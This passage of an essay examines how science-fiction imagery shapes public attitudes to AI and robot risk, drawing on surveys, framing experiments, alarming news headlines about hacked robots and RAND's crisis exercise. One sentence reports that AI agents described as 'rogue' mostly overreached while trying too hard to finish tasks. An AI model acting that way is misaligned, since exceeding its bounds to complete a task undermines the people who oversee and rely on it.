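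Comparing viewers with non-viewers avoids that problem, but makes it hard to tell whether fiction causes the difference in their attitudes. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey to examine whether science fiction viewing, news use and conversations about technology predict attitudes to AI. Much of this research starts from cultivation theory, the idea that heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. But a correlation would also appear if people who already feared or loved robots chose to watch more films about them. Suppose 60% of science fiction fans and 40% of other people worried about household robots. The 20-point gap could come from the films, from the kind of person who watches them, or from both.

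Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed young adults and distinguished what people can imagine from what they think is likely. Someone who has seen a similar scene on screen may easily picture 1,000 delivery robots storming a bank, yet think it unlikely. A survey of what people can imagine could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from a survey of what they expect, even about the same person. Vicsek and Pinter consider the effects of dystopian stories on the public still under-researched. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a 2026 review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the influence is complex and depends heavily on context.

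Experiments can separate causation from correlation because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. The largest recent ones tested the effects of warnings about AI, not of films. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed different portrayals of AI's risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom across three online experiments. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, reports that concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings.

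This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people who hear about the end of the world stop caring about smaller problems. But reading a warning once is different from growing up with forty years of *Terminator* films. The present problems in the study, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, also get constant news coverage. Most people have never heard of an update channel, so a bigger threat may more easily distract them from a faulty one.

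### Terminators in the news

Fiction also reaches people through the news, where editors use it to illustrate real events. According to the Royal Society, the Terminator was the "image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discussed AI safety. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says of the group's early work, "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it."

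Recent headlines about robots and AI agents also use images from fiction. Malwarebytes, a security company, called its article on the DJI vacuum cleaners "Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army". The coder, Azdoufal, mostly got data from strangers' vacuums, whereas "army" implies that they followed his orders. The researchers who hacked Unitree's robots made a similar reference when they called their own talk "Skynet Starter Kit". Headlines about OpenAI's agents often called them "rogue", which suggests rebellion, although most of the agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task.

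The Verge's headline on the Yarbo mowers, "A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower", is at least as alarming as one about a robot army, and it describes what happened, including the fact that a person was at the controls. English-language headlines about the stalled machines in Wuhan mostly used "glitch", "chaos" and "outage". Judging by these few examples, writers invoke armies and Skynet when someone has hacked the machines, and use the language of ordinary breakdowns when the machines have merely stopped. If that pattern is general, readers would come to see hacked robots as a menace and stalled ones as a nuisance, though the stalled ones have so far inconvenienced many more people.

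*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a suitable design for testing whether such wording changes minds. Participants answered questions about AI, read one of several randomly assigned packets of news and background material, and then answered again. Only some packets used human-like language for AI systems, so the researchers could compare how far each wording shifted people's views. A similar experiment could give two groups the same article about the DJI vacuums under different headlines, one with "robot army" and the other with "login flaw exposes 6,700 vacuums", and ask both groups how many of the machines had moved.

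### Whether the stories help

One of the two main complaints from people who think the stories do harm is that exciting dangers draw attention away from dull ones. The Royal Society warned in 2018 that too much attention to implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, and it listed the robustness of digital infrastructure first among them. The CrowdStrike outage in 2024 was a failure of that kind, though it would be unfair to blame films for it.

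The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi weaken this complaint for individual readers. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. But newspaper space and parliamentary time are more limited than people's capacity for worry, and surveys of the public won't detect when a committee spends an afternoon on robot uprisings instead of signing keys.

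The other complaint is that the stories make serious warnings sound silly. When Hoes announced her results on social media, for example, she summed up the existential risks as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted her finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". The label lets a speaker reject a claim without saying which step of it is wrong. It would be a poor answer to Karnofsky, whose argument has numbers one can check, and a worse one to Makris, who pinned a man to the ground from another continent. But examples like this show only that people use the label, not that it persuades anybody.

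Extreme warnings may also fail with people who take them seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations and were looking for messages that would mobilise people, which is a different goal from informing them. If the result carries over to robots, warning that a row of stalled taxis could block an ambulance would be more effective than warning of an uprising, which is also less likely to happen.

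Stories can also help people imagine an unfamiliar risk before it happens. Sarah Baker, who studies how popular culture portrays AI, suggests that stories about uncontrollable programs may serve as a warning about where AI is heading. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops cited nuclear power as a precedent, because they thought public fear had helped make engineers take safety seriously from the start. The comparison is imperfect, because people feared nuclear energy after seeing photographs of Hiroshima, and nothing similar has happened with robots.

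Fiction is useful because it can explain a mechanism quickly. Viewers of *I, Robot* can see why it might be unwise for every household robot to take instructions from one computer. Viewers of *Battlestar Galactica* can see why a ship with different software might survive an attack that disables the rest of the fleet, which takes several pages of formulas to show properly. Researchers use stories too. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their *AI 2027* forecast as a story, and Vermeer and colleagues made their case partly with an imagined attack on the Los Angeles ports. How useful a story is depends on whether its mechanism is right. By that test, the network link in *I, Robot* is much more useful than the ending, in which the robots become peaceful as soon as the central computer, VIKI, is destroyed.

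RAND's work shows how hard it is to avoid the imagery of science fiction. Its researchers distance their scenarios from the genre, yet RAND called its crisis exercise Robot Insurgency. The name probably helps persuade busy officials to attend. But it also implies that there are rebels, so if the players knew it beforehand, it may have hinted at whom to blame. RAND could test this by running the same exercise under a more neutral title, such as Fleet Failure, and comparing whom the players suspect in the first half-hour.
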